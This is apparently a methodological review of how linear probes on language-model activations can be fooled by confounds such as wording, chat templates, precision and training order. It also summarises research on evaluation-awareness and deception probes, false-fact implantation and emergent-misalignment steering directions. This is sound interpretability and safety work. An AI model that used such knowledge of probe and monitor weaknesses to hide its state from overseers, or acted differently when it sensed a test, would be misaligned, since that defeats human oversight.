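| Last token | 0.9935 | 1.0000 |
| Last token of the query | 0.0645 | 1.0000 |
| First token of the response | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Average over the system prompt | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The evidence in *Who Do You Think You Are?* (Canivel, 2026) does not support its conclusion that the unmodified model has no internal representation of corporate identity, and therefore no identity vector to monitor or edit. The system prompts contain words such as "Claude" and "Anthropic", so a bag-of-words classifier will score 100 per cent whether or not the model also forms a representation of the company. No probe could beat that score, so the experiment does not test whether such a representation exists.

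Activations averaged over the system prompt are the same for all 129 queries in a condition, apart from rounding, because the system prompt comes before the query and its tokens cannot attend to later ones. The 774 rows therefore contain at most six distinct vectors, and nearly every test row is a copy of a training row. The probe will score 100 per cent at any layer where the six vectors differ. Canivel nevertheless considers this average particularly decisive, because the probe matched the baseline at all 42 layers.

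The project's behavioural results suggest that identity reaches later activations. The model mentioned its assigned company or assistant in 77 per cent of 48 responses when the prompt identified it as Gemini, and in 96 per cent when the prompt identified it as Zeta, the assistant of a fictional company called NovaCorp. With no company in the prompt, it never did. A language model computes the probability of each next token from its final activation, so when it is about to write "Zeta", that activation must make the name likely. These results are consistent with Canivel's explanation that the model retrieves the name from the prompt whenever it needs it. They do not show that the model maintains a representation of identity between mentions.

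The score of 0.0645 suggests a problem with the procedure. It corresponds to 10 correct answers out of 155, and guessing would give 10 or fewer less than once in 1,000 attempts. The score of 0.9935 corresponds to 154 out of 155. A test set of 155 rows is one fifth of 774, rounded up. Since 155 is not a multiple of six, the test set cannot have consisted of whole queries with all six conditions, so some queries must have appeared in both the training and test sets.

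A probe that finds nothing should score about 0.17, yet Canivel counts this score as part of a clean null result. The activations at the end of a query may have depended much more on the query than on the system prompt. The probe would then match a test row to training rows from the same query, all of which have labels different from the test row's. This is only a conjecture, and a coding error, such as reading the wrong token in some conditions, could also explain the score.

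### Testing a persona that the prompt states

A better test would use prompts in which the words alone do not reveal the persona. The researcher could write "You are Norvane's assistant, and Pelluma is a competitor" and swap the names to make a second prompt. The two prompts contain the same words, so a bag-of-words baseline gets 50 per cent if both are in the same fold. A classifier that uses pairs of adjacent words could still learn that "Norvane's assistant" indicates Norvane, so she should also phrase the test prompts differently from the training prompts.

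For assistants from real companies, a researcher could fit the probe on prompts that name the assistant and test it on prompts that only describe it. If a probe fitted on "You are Gemini" also worked on "You are the assistant from the company that makes Android", shared wording could not explain the transfer, and the model would have connected the description to the name. That would support the claim that the model represents the persona, although the probe might still be detecting the topic of Google rather than the role the prompt assigns.

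Statistical correction cannot replace such prompts when the label and the confound coincide. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which stood for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of an observation). A probe on the last input token at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. They then used regression to remove whatever the activations shared with the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, with chance at 33.3, and they concluded that the probe had detected only task format.

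The fall was inevitable, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. A regression that includes the benchmark predicts, for each row i, roughly the average activation c_k of its class k. The remainder is

rᵢ = hᵢ − c_k

which averages to about zero in every class. A linear probe relies mainly on differences between class averages, and none are left. If Qwen3-14B had a perfect representation of deduction, this step would have removed it too. Their conclusion may be right, but the regression cannot distinguish it from the alternative.

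The same would happen if the researcher removed information about the company from the activations of her ferry copies. She could reasonably remove information about response length, because each copy writes both long and short responses, and the two companies' copies would still differ at any given length.

### Corporate identity in the weights

In the second phase, Canivel fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT on documents about four fictional AI companies. TokenMax charges by the token, SafeFirst relies on a reputation for safety, OpenCommons promotes open-source software, and SearchPlus earns its money from advertising. Each LoRA adapter had rank 4 and was trained on 100 texts in 15 update steps. The probe had five classes, one for each company and a fifth that was probably a control adapter trained only on business documents, although it may have been the base model.

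At the first token of the response, a probe at layer 3 of 42 identified the class of every held-out row. Accuracy declined through the middle layers. When the labels were shuffled, the 95th percentile of the probe's scores was 30 per cent. A bag-of-words classifier on the generated text scored 0 per cent on held-out data and 18 per cent in cross-validation, where chance was 20 per cent. Because the probe succeeded and the text baseline failed, Canivel concludes that fine-tuning created a genuine internal representation of identity.

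Wording is an unlikely explanation for the probe's result, but the probe's position is better evidence of this than the baseline's failure. An activation at the first response token cannot reflect words the model has not yet written. If all the adapters received the same queries, the only text that could differ is that first token, so a baseline given only that token would show whether wording explains the result.

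The adapters' outputs may still differ in wording, even though the baseline failed. SafeFirst refused 86.7 per cent of 30 borderline requests and OpenCommons refused 63.3 per cent, and refusals have a recognisable vocabulary. A baseline can also miss obvious information. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, two benchmarks had four answer options per question and the third had two. A classifier using only the number of options could identify every problem from the third benchmark and guess between the other two, for an accuracy of 66.7 per cent, but their baseline scored 33.3 per cent.

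The baseline's accuracy of exactly zero also needs explaining. For shuffled labels, Canivel reports a 95th percentile accuracy of about 30 per cent, which is what guessing among five classes would give on 40 to 50 rows. If the baseline's test set was about that large, guessing would get every row wrong at most about once in 7,500 attempts.

The five adapters may have given nearly identical responses to many queries, and the split may have put some of those responses in the training set and others in the test set. A classifier that matched texts would then always choose a wrong label. This would not explain the 18 per cent in cross-validation unless those folds kept the responses to a query together. Alternatively, the baseline's test set may have contained a class that was missing from its training set. The probe labelled every row correctly, so it cannot have used such a split, and its score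 would then not be comparable with the baseline's. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the baseline's cross-validated score is more believable than its test score.

Even if a sound baseline scored at chance, that would rule out only wording as the explanation. With one adapter per class, each training run could leave a constant offset that produces the same perfect score, even if none of the adapters had learned anything about a company. The early layer makes this more plausible. At layer 3, the first token of a response has received little information from the query, so the base activations may vary little between queries. A small offset would then be many standard deviations wide. As later layers bring in more of the query, the variation grows and the offset becomes harder to detect, which would explain the decline. This too is a conjecture, but the researcher could check it by comparing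 the size of the offset with the spread of the base activations at each layer.

Canivel partly accepts this reading. After finding that steering along the layer-3 direction had no effect on refusals, Canivel describes the direction as a marker of a model's fine-tuning rather than a unified concept of identity. That description fits the data better than "genuine identity encoding".

A later control in the project further weakens the link between refusals and corporate identity. *Technical AI Safety*, Canivel's overview of the work, reports that an adapter trained on documents about CautionCorp, a fictional logistics company, refused 83.3 per cent of the borderline requests. The documents used the same cautious style as SafeFirst's but described a different kind of business, so Canivel attributes the increase in refusals to the style of the training texts. The adapter could also help to interpret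 the probe. If a probe fitted without CautionCorp labelled the CautionCorp adapter's activations as SafeFirst, it would probably be detecting the effect of a cautious style.

### Forcing identical text

The most direct way to remove wording as an explanation is to make every checkpoint process the same words. The researcher writes or stores a response, appends it to the prompt, and records each copy's activations as it processes the text instead of letting it generate its own. For each text, the rows from the two ferry copies then differ only in the weights:

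h_N(x) − h_P(x) = (b_N − b_P) + (r_N(x) − r_P(x))

When every model processes the same texts, response length, vocabulary and formatting can't distinguish the models. A surface baseline is still worth running because it should score exactly at chance if all copies of a text stay in the same fold. Any other score points to a mistake in the data. Bersia and Gaintseva also held the text constant, using fixed replies to requests for a clue, and their probes still identified the secret word every time.

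Forced text does not remove the offset, so it cannot distinguish a persona from a training run. It may also hide the state that the researcher wants to study. A copy that would have introduced itself as Norvane's assistant is in an unusual situation when it is made to say only "I understand". *A deception probe result changed* tested probes for deception by running stored responses from an earlier study through five small models. The probes mostly ranked deceptive responses below honest ones, with AUCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The models had not written the deceptive responses, so their activations reflected how they process someone else's deception, which may differ from how they process their own.

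Testing the probe at the last token of the prompt avoids this difficulty, because all the copies have processed the same text and none has begun to respond. If the probe works at that token, on forced text, and on free responses, differences in wording can't fully explain its success. If it works only on free responses, it probably depends on what the copies write.

### Length, special characters and format

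A full text baseline tests many features at once, but researchers can also test whether one suspected feature explains a probe's performance by training a classifier on that feature alone. Nguyen and colleagues did this for their probe, which distinguishes test prompts from ordinary use. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, compared with 0.816 for the probe. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations.

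These controls show only that neither length nor special characters alone could have produced the score. A combination of such features might have, and so might vocabulary or layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure.

They also used random directions as a baseline, but this does not test for text confounds. It tests only whether the classes are so far apart that almost any direction would separate them. In the earlier example of two training runs, the small shifts would separate the runs almost perfectly along the best direction but hardly at all along a random one. Beating random directions is therefore no evidence that the probe detects more than a mark left by the training run.

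To separate format from the property of interest, a researcher has to vary the two independently. Devbunova (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* The usual training data for evaluation-awareness probes contrast benchmark questions with ordinary chat requests, so the purpose of the prompt and its format vary together. Devbunova added the two missing combinations. A language model rewrote chat messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems to produce ordinary requests in a benchmark format. Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark MuTual served as evaluation prompts in a casual format. The benchmark questions were about twice as long as the chat requests, so Devbunova selected requests that matched the questions' distribution of lengths.

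The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that each probe at layer 24 classified as an evaluation. The standard probe was trained on the usual contrast, and the paired probe was trained on all four combinations.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
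| Chat requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting the chat requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was not responding to formality. Some of the rewritten questions initially included answers by mistake. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, so the flawed control had hidden part of the probe's reliance on format.

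This shows that matching length is not enough to remove a format confound. It does not directly refute Nguyen and colleagues, who used a larger model and chose a probe fitted on pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer "A" or "B".

The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. But Devbunova trained and tested it on separate parts of the same four datasets, so it could have succeeded by learning to recognise each dataset. For example, all the casual evaluation prompts came from MuTual, so a probe that recognised MuTual's style of dialogue would classify them correctly. Testing on a fifth dataset from another source would help settle this.

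For the ferry copies, the equivalent design would cross the company with the style of its training documents. The developer would train one Norvane copy on cautious legal prose and another on cheerful advertising, and do the same for Pelluma. A probe fitted only on the cautious Norvane and cheerful Pelluma copies could separate them by company or by style. Its predictions for the other two copies would show which difference it had used.

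### Text that the chat template adds

A model may process text that the researcher did not write. A chat template is code that converts a conversation into the format the model expects. It adds markers for each speaker's turn, and some templates also insert a default system prompt.

*Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment* describes how this affected a project on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The author fine-tuned the model on 10,000 conversations intended to make it helpful and harmless, without specifying a system prompt. The template silently added "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant" to each one. It also added this text to the tests that the author thought were a clean baseline.

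The author found the problem by trying different system prompts, among which the sentence about Qwen mattered most. With that sentence, a judge model rated 4.99 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, averaged over 26 prompts, compared with 2.08 per cent with only "You are a helpful assistant". Two further training runs with different seeds gave 5.20 against 1.05 per cent and 5.36 against 1.68 per cent. The original model gave no misaligned answers either way, so fine-tuning had made the model sensitive to a sentence that previously made no difference. The effect is small, and the author did not test whether it depends on the named identity or whether any constant sentence would have done the same.

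The project measured answers rather than activations, but a probe would have the same problem. If one checkpoint's template adds an identity sentence and another's does not, the probe can separate the checkpoints by that sentence. A surface baseline that uses only the researcher's own prompts would score at chance, so the probe's result would look like evidence about the weights. In a study of persona prompts, a "no system prompt" condition may still include text saying that the model is Qwen.

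A default sentence in the system prompt can also cause problems when every checkpoint receives it. If the sentence was present throughout fine-tuning, the model may show learned behaviour more strongly with it than without it. A probe fitted with the sentence in place might then fail when a developer deploys the model with a different system prompt.

To prevent this, the researcher should decode the exact token sequence, compare the resulting text across checkpoints and give it to the surface baseline. She should also set the system prompt explicitly in training and testing, then repeat the test without the identity sentence. Leaving the system prompt field blank does not reliably remove that sentence.

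### Precision and extraction sessions

Even when two checkpoints process identical tokens, their recorded activations can differ for reasons unrelated to training. Suppose a researcher records the Norvane copy's activations on Monday and the Pelluma copy's on Friday, after a software update. Each copy's data then comes from a different session, so the probe can use any systematic difference between the sessions to distinguish the copies.

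Changing the number format or graphics processor could offset a model's values, but it may add mostly noise because rounding errors go in both directions and tend to average out. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds each value by up to about 0.4 per cent. Float16, another 16-bit format, rounds by up to 0.05 per cent but cannot represent values above 65,504.

Compressing the weights by quantisation is riskier. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often four, which replaces a matrix W with a slightly different matrix W + E. The error E is the same for every input, so, like the weight change from fine-tuning, it adds both a constant vector and an input-dependent part to the output. This error largely cancels in the comparison if both ferry copies use the same quantised base weights. If only one copy is quantised, the probe may separate the two by the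 quantisation alone. Canivel's pipeline trained its adapters on 4-bit weights, so a fair comparison with the base model would need the base model in 4-bit form too.

Some software keeps an adapter separate from the original weights, but some adds it to them and rounds the result, which can erase very small changes.

Errors in the averaging can turn response length into an apparent difference in internal state. When a program processes several responses together, it fills the shorter ones with padding tokens to make them equally long. Suppose a response has n real tokens with an average activation of h̄ and the program pads it to length L. If the code includes the padding by mistake, the result is

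(n/L) h̄ + (1 − n/L) h_pad

where h_pad is the average activation of the padding tokens. A copy that writes shorter responses would then have activations closer to h_pad, even if h̄ were the same for both copies.

Automatic fallbacks can also change the model. Sahoo and colleagues' code would have replaced Qwen3-14B with a smaller model if the GPU had less than 64 GB of free memory. They confirm that this never happened. Whether a fallback occurred is worth recording for every checkpoint, along with the number format, software versions, batch size and template.

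The researcher can test for such artefacts by extracting activations from the same checkpoint in both sessions and fitting a probe to tell the sessions apart. If both versions of each prompt are in the same fold, accuracy should be about 50 per cent. Higher accuracy means that the extraction itself affects the activations. She can then process the prompts in small batches, alternating between the copies in random order, so that changes in equipment or software are no longer correlated with the company.

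## Can a probe tell which training set a fact came from?

The training-set design avoids most of these problems. A researcher trains one ferry copy on both companies' documents, and the probe predicts which set of documents mentioned a given employee. Every row comes from the same weights, template and software, so none of these can reveal the label.

The offset cannot reveal it either. The activation for a name x is still h₀(x) + b_m + r_m(x), and b_m is the same for every name. When the researcher subtracts the average activation for the Pelluma names from the average for the Norvane names, b_m cancels and leaves

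(h̄₀,N − h̄₀,P) + (r̄_N − r̄_P)

where the bars mark averages over each group. The first bracket is the difference that the base model would already show between the two groups of names. If the developer assigned the names to companies at random, it is zero apart from chance. A probe that succeeds on new names must then rely on what fine-tuning did differently to the two groups.

This design also provides many independent cases, because each name has its own label. One training run with several thousand names is therefore enough for a permutation test that would otherwise need many checkpoints, but the result applies only to that run.

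Names that hint at the facts would spoil the design. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of invented people to train models on. In one dataset, the people's attributes matched the apparent origins of their names, and a model that had never seen the biographies gave the right country for 36 per cent of the people. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, the model's accuracy fell to 2 per cent.

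### Six datasets in a known order

Krasheninnikov and colleagues removed such hints in their experiment on Llama-3.2-1B by using random three-token aliases, such as "sjdhf". Each of the six sets covered about 2,600 of the 16,000 people, with four question-and-answer pairs per person on topics such as date of birth and occupation. The model trained on each set for five epochs before moving on to the next. In a second version of the data, the aliases were phrases like "prickly cyan mouse", and the facts appeared in thousands of sentence forms.

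After training, they asked the model about every alias using a question format that was not in the training data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activations before the model answered. All the aliases in a version have the same number of tokens, so the activations line up position by position. For each pair of training sets, they fitted a logistic regression at every layer and token position, using 80 per cent of the aliases, and tested it on the rest.

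Probes told the first and last training sets apart with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart, especially early ones such as the first and second, which differed less clearly than the fifth and sixth. The signal was strongest at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question, in the second half of the model's 16 layers. Choosing the best layer and position cannot explain accuracy above 90 per cent. With more than 1,000 test names in each split, the best of a couple of hundred probes guessing at random would reach only about 54 per cent.

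The three checks that brought accuracy down to 50 per cent each exclude a different explanation. The model without fine-tuning is a surface baseline. It processed the same questions, so the probe would have scored above 50 per cent on it if the aliases hinted at the set. Shuffling the labels tests for leakage in the procedure. Mixing the six sets together from the start is the most informative check. Each name still belonged to one set and the model still trained on all the facts, but the probe could no longer tell the sets apart, so it had been detecting the order of training rather than membership of a set.

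Krasheninnikov and colleagues also averaged the activations within each set, which gave six vectors, c₁ to c₆. They defined an axis by averaging c₁ − c₆ over two training runs and four test questions, then projected the averages from four runs onto it. In every run, the six averages fell in the exact order of training, roughly along a straight line. Two of the runs had helped define the axis, so it is unsurprising that their first and last sets lay far apart. The other two runs played no part in defining it, and in each of them a random ordering of the six sets would have had only a 1 in 720 chance of matching the training order.

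Most other axes gave the same order, even c₅ − c₆, which involves only the two most recent sets. Axes between neighbouring older sets, such as c₁ − c₂, misplaced a few of the averages. In a different projection, the averages follow a slight curve instead of a straight line.

The differences between the six averages are small compared with the variation between names. The plane that best captures the spread of the averages contains only 1.13 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the sets overlap heavily on a plot. The probe can still tell the sets apart by giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary little.

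The effect appears in more than one model and with more than one training method. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found it in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. When they trained a single LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on all six sets in sequence, the probes reached about 85 per cent accuracy. The effect also appeared without repeated examples. With 20 different examples per person, each seen once, accuracy matched that of the original data with phrase-like aliases.

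### Recency, familiarity or something else

The "order of training" that the direction marks could be when a name first appeared in training, when it last appeared, or how familiar the name is, since a model partly forgets old material as it learns new material. Three follow-up experiments help distinguish these possibilities.

| Experiment | First exposure predicts | Latest exposure predicts | Familiarity predicts | Result |
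|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an old set as a seventh stage | No move | Move to the recent end | Move towards the recent end | Moved to the recent end |
| Give one set 15 passes instead of 5 | Same gap from the previous set | Wider gap | Wider gap | Wider gap |
| Train on all six sets mixed for 30 more passes | Order remains | Order disappears | Order fades | Order remained, but weaker |

The first experiment rules out time since first exposure as the explanation. In some cases the sets that originally followed the repeated one moved with it, reversing their order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take the second experiment as evidence that the amount of training matters. But that experiment does not separate amount from recency, because a longer stage also puts more training between its set and the previous one.

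The result of the mixed training is the hardest to explain. The probe's accuracy at telling the first set from the last fell from over 90 to about 63 per cent, and from about 80 to about 60 per cent with the phrase-like aliases. By then the model had seen every set equally recently, so accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent if the probe detected only how recently the model had seen each set.

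An average over all exposures might seem to fit better. After k mixed passes, each name has had five passes in its own stage and k in the mixture, so the gap between the average exposure times of the first and last sets has shrunk to

5 / (5 + k)

of its original size. That is one half after five mixed passes and one seventh after 30. Accuracy should have kept falling along with the gap, but it stayed nearly flat after the first few passes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has no reason to remove a difference that does not interfere with the task, and they leave the exact interpretation open.

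That the order leaves any mark follows from how gradient descent works. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, analyses a model that takes one small step on dataset A and one on dataset B. The second step starts from weights that the first has already moved, so its gradient is slightly different. With g for the gradients at the starting weights, H for the matrices of second derivatives and η for the step size, reversing the order changes the final weights by

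θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney calculated the right-hand side for four language models and used it to identify which of two trained models had seen A first. This was correct in 92 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing, though the trace weakened with further training. The formula explains why order matters, but not why activations for thousands of unrelated names line up along one direction.

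Krasheninnikov and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each training stage and projected all six sets, including those the model had not yet been trained on. The unseen sets lay at one end, older sets came next and the latest lay at the other end. The sets also fell in training order along an axis built from the difference between unseen names and names from the first set. Earlier work had found that probes can detect whether a model recognises a name. Recognition and recency may therefore be the same signal, or both may reflect some form of confidence.

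The signal is tied mainly to names, so a probe can identify when a model learned about a person much better than when it learned a particular fact about them. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in two training stages but used different questions in each, such as date of birth in one and occupation in the other. Probes identified which stage had contained a given question only about 60 per cent of the time, and even this signal disappeared after mixed training.

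### Balancing simple statistics

A familiar name might produce longer activation vectors or more confident predictions, and a probe could use either. In a model trained in two stages, the average length of the activation at the last token was 15.43 for the first training set and 16.14 for the second, a gap of 0.635 standard deviations. If the lengths follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier using only length would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Two tokens earlier, the average lengths were the same, but probes were still right about 70 per cent of the time.

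To test such explanations more thoroughly, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the two sets match on many statistics at once:

1. For each name, calculate six statistics of the activation vector: its length, its largest value, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its coordinates. (Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are.)
2. Divide the range of each statistic into N intervals, which creates N⁶ bins. They tried values of N from 5 to 75.
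3. In each bin, randomly discard names from the larger group until both sets have the same number. A bin with names from only one set drops out.
4. Fit a probe on the names that remain.
5. Fit a second probe on a random sample of the same size, and a third on all the training names.
6. Test all three on the same held-out names.

The second probe is needed because balancing discards data, which lowers accuracy by itself. Only the difference in accuracy between the first and second probes can be evidence against the signal.

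They repeated the procedure with seven statistics of the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The statistics were the largest logit, the entropy of the resulting probabilities (low when the prediction is confident), logsumexp (a measure of the logits' overall size), and the same four descriptions of the logits' distribution.

Balancing the activation statistics reduced accuracy by more than random sampling did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing the logit statistics did so at two positions, where the reduction was larger. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then generated 20 continuations from each position and balanced the sets on how uncertain and varied these were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but it remained well above chance.

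*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports a quick experiment that suggests a related explanation. In the second half of Llama-3.2-1B's layers, except the last, a linear function of the activation at a token explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the logit the model had given that token when predicting it (R² above 0.6). A model that has just trained on the alias "sjdhf" should assign its later tokens a higher probability than those of an alias it learned long ago, so a recency probe might simply measure that probability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation, because balancing the likelihoods of earlier tokens, together with related measures, made almost no difference at most positions.

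Dividing each of six statistics into 15 intervals gives about 11.4 million bins for 12,800 training names, so many names have no counterpart in the other set and are dropped. Wider intervals keep more names but leave differences within each bin. The held-out names were not balanced, so a probe relying on a feature correlated with length could still benefit from the length difference when tested. The activation and logit statistics were balanced in separate rounds, so the procedure did not control for combinations across the two groups.

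A more important limitation is that all six activation statistics stay the same when the vector's coordinates are rearranged, whereas a linear probe depends on which coordinates are large. If the model represents familiarity as a direction, balancing these statistics may not remove it. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the probe measures only the size of the activations or the model's immediate confidence, but it may well be measuring familiarity in a broader sense.

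### Training the model to name the stage

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model itself could report an alias's training stage. They took a model trained on two sets in sequence and fine-tuned it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B, using only the aliases reserved for fitting probes. On the other aliases, the model answered correctly 79.8 per cent of the time.

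Memorised answers could not have helped with those aliases, so the extra training must have connected the model's output to something that already distinguished the two sets. The model, and not only an outside classifier, can therefore learn to use the signal. But the training built this connection by changing the model's weights, much as fitting a probe builds one outside the model, so it does not show that the model uses the signal without such training.

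### Order or content

The six sets contained the same kinds of facts about the same kinds of people, so training order was the only systematic difference. The ferry documents also differ in content, but if the developer trains on one company's documents first, a probe's accuracy may reflect only how recently the model was trained on each company's documents.

The simplest remedy is to shuffle both companies' documents together during training. A probe that still succeeds must rely on something other than recency, such as the documents' content, provided that the names give no hint and the two companies' employees appear equally often. The developer can also train a second copy of the model in the reverse order. When applied to the second copy, a probe fitted on the first should rank most employees the wrong way round if it detects recency, and the right way round if it detects the company.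 The researcher should compare AUCs rather than accuracies, because the second copy's offset may shift all the scores together.

Recency can also interfere with probes for other properties. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents about each fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They used probes, among other methods, to compare the implanted facts with genuine knowledge. The model learned the implanted facts after its genuine knowledge, so a probe might separate the two by recency without detecting any difference in belief. But recency cannot explain all of their findings. Although they implanted all the facts in the same way, those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, had distinct internal representations, while more plausible ones often resembled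 genuine knowledge.

Probes for the content itself have been much less successful. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes as a comparison for methods that use one language model to describe another's activations in words. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of 200 invented people and interviews with them. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game, with up to ten possible values for each attribute. They then prompted the model with "My name is" followed by a name and recorded the layer 15 activation at the last token. For each attribute, they fitted a logistic regression on 160 people and tested it on the other 40, who were also in the fine-tuning data.

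In the first version of the study, the probes were right 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Over six attributes and 40 people, that is about 60 correct answers, compared with 24 expected from guessing, so the activations contain some of the information. In the published version, accuracy on individual attributes ranges from 18 to 38 per cent. The lowest is seven correct answers out of 40, and guessing among ten equally common values would do at least as well about one time in ten.

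The model had learned some of the facts despite these scores. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly in the first version, it recalled the right sport 91 per cent of the time but the right country only 21 per cent. The probes had to fit 4,096 weights from about 16 examples of each value, whereas the recency probes had thousands of names. The prompt also mentioned a person without asking anything about them. The model may retrieve a favourite sport only when a question requires it, and the activation at the end of the name would then contain little for a probe to find.

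*Activation Oracles* (2025) adds some support for this. Models trained on a similar set of invented people answered more than 80 per cent of open questions correctly when the wording matched their training, as in "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" On yes-or-no questions about the same facts, they scored about 55 per cent, close to guessing. The paper suggests that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. Or the models may be able to retrieve the facts only through the form of question they learned. Fitting a probe while a model answers the yes-or-no questions would help distinguish these explanations.

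## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Fine-tuning may give the two ferry copies a difference that a probe detects perfectly but that has no effect on anything they write. What an activation does depends on the layers after it, and those layers may hardly respond to the direction that the probe relies on. If y is some output of the model, such as the log-probability of the word "Norvane", then a small push of size α along a unit vector v changes it by about

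y(h + αv) − y(h) ≈ α ∇y(h)·v

where ∇y(h), the gradient, points in the direction that raises y fastest. Fitting a probe never involves y, so a perfect score is compatible with a gradient at right angles to v. To test for use, researchers can push activations along the direction, remove the direction, or swap activations between two runs.

### Steering along the direction

A steering test needs more than a vector and a prompt:

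1. Choose a vector and scale it to length 1.
2. Measure the average length of the activations at the chosen layer, and express every strength α as a fraction of it.
3. Add αv at the chosen tokens while the model runs, for several positive and negative strengths.
4. Confirm that the model's next-token probabilities differ from those of the unsteered run.
5. Score the behaviour of interest and, separately, whether the text is still coherent.
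6. Repeat everything with random vectors of the same length.

The difference between the ferry copies' average activations is usually a safer steering vector than the probe's weights w, which can point in a very different direction. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and differs by 2 on average between the copies, and another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and differs by 0.05. If the two are uncorrelated, the best weights are proportional to (2/10², 0.05/0.1²), or (0.02, 5). These weights lie almost entirely along the second coordinate, even though the copies differ almost entirely in the first. Steering along w would therefore move the activations to values that neither copy normally produces. The difference in averages also has a natural unit, since adding it once to the Pelluma copy's activations reproduces the average shift between the copies.

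Random vectors are a necessary but weak control. In 3,584 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has about a sixtieth of its length along the gradient, and so about a sixtieth of the greatest possible effect. Almost any direction in which activations naturally vary may have a larger effect. For an identity probe, a stricter control is the difference between two Norvane runs, scaled to the same length. If this difference changes the answers as much as the Norvane–Pelluma difference does, the effect is not specific to the company.

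Adding a probe's weight vector to a model's activations does sometimes change its behaviour. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B which of two tasks it would complete, and used its choices to estimate how strongly it preferred each task (the task's utility). A linear probe on the activation at the end of each task prompt predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. They then added the probe's weight vector to the activations on the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from those of the other. As the strength went from −6 to +6 per cent of the average activation length, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random vector of the same length had no effect. They chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, which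 matters little given the size of the effect.

Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 and best at layer 23, whereas the probe generalised best at layer 32. A researcher who steers only at the layer with the highest probe score may therefore miss an effect.

The same vector also steered the model when a prompt gave it another persona. Across six personas, the average probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. The probe's predictions transferred less well. The default Assistant's probe predicted an "evil" persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24, while those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's own. The +0.24 correlation fits the full paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which says that some of the information transfers, better than it fits the conference abstract, which calls the representation largely shared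 across personas.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do not require a probe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, obtains two contrasting groups of responses, and takes the difference between their average activations. Adding a negative multiple of this vector suppresses the trait.

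### Moving a direction into another model

If a direction changes behaviour only in the model it came from, it may depend on accidents of that training run. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on code with security flaws and subtracted the average activation on their aligned responses from the average on their misaligned ones. They then added the resulting direction to a model that shared only its original pretraining with the source model.

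Steering with misalignment directions from three training seeds gave an average of 2.83 per cent misaligned responses, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random vectors of the same length. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned responses to define a direction. In a larger run with a single seed, the rate was 3.55 per cent with the misalignment direction, 0.90 per cent with a random one and 0.55 per cent with no steering. A sentiment direction, used to control for the effect of adding any meaningful vector, gave 0.38 per cent. Misalignment rose with steering strength up to a point, after which the text became incoherent. The effect is small, but it also appeared on 20 questions that were not used to define the direction, where 6.3 per cent of responses were misaligned, compared with 3.4 per cent for a random vector.

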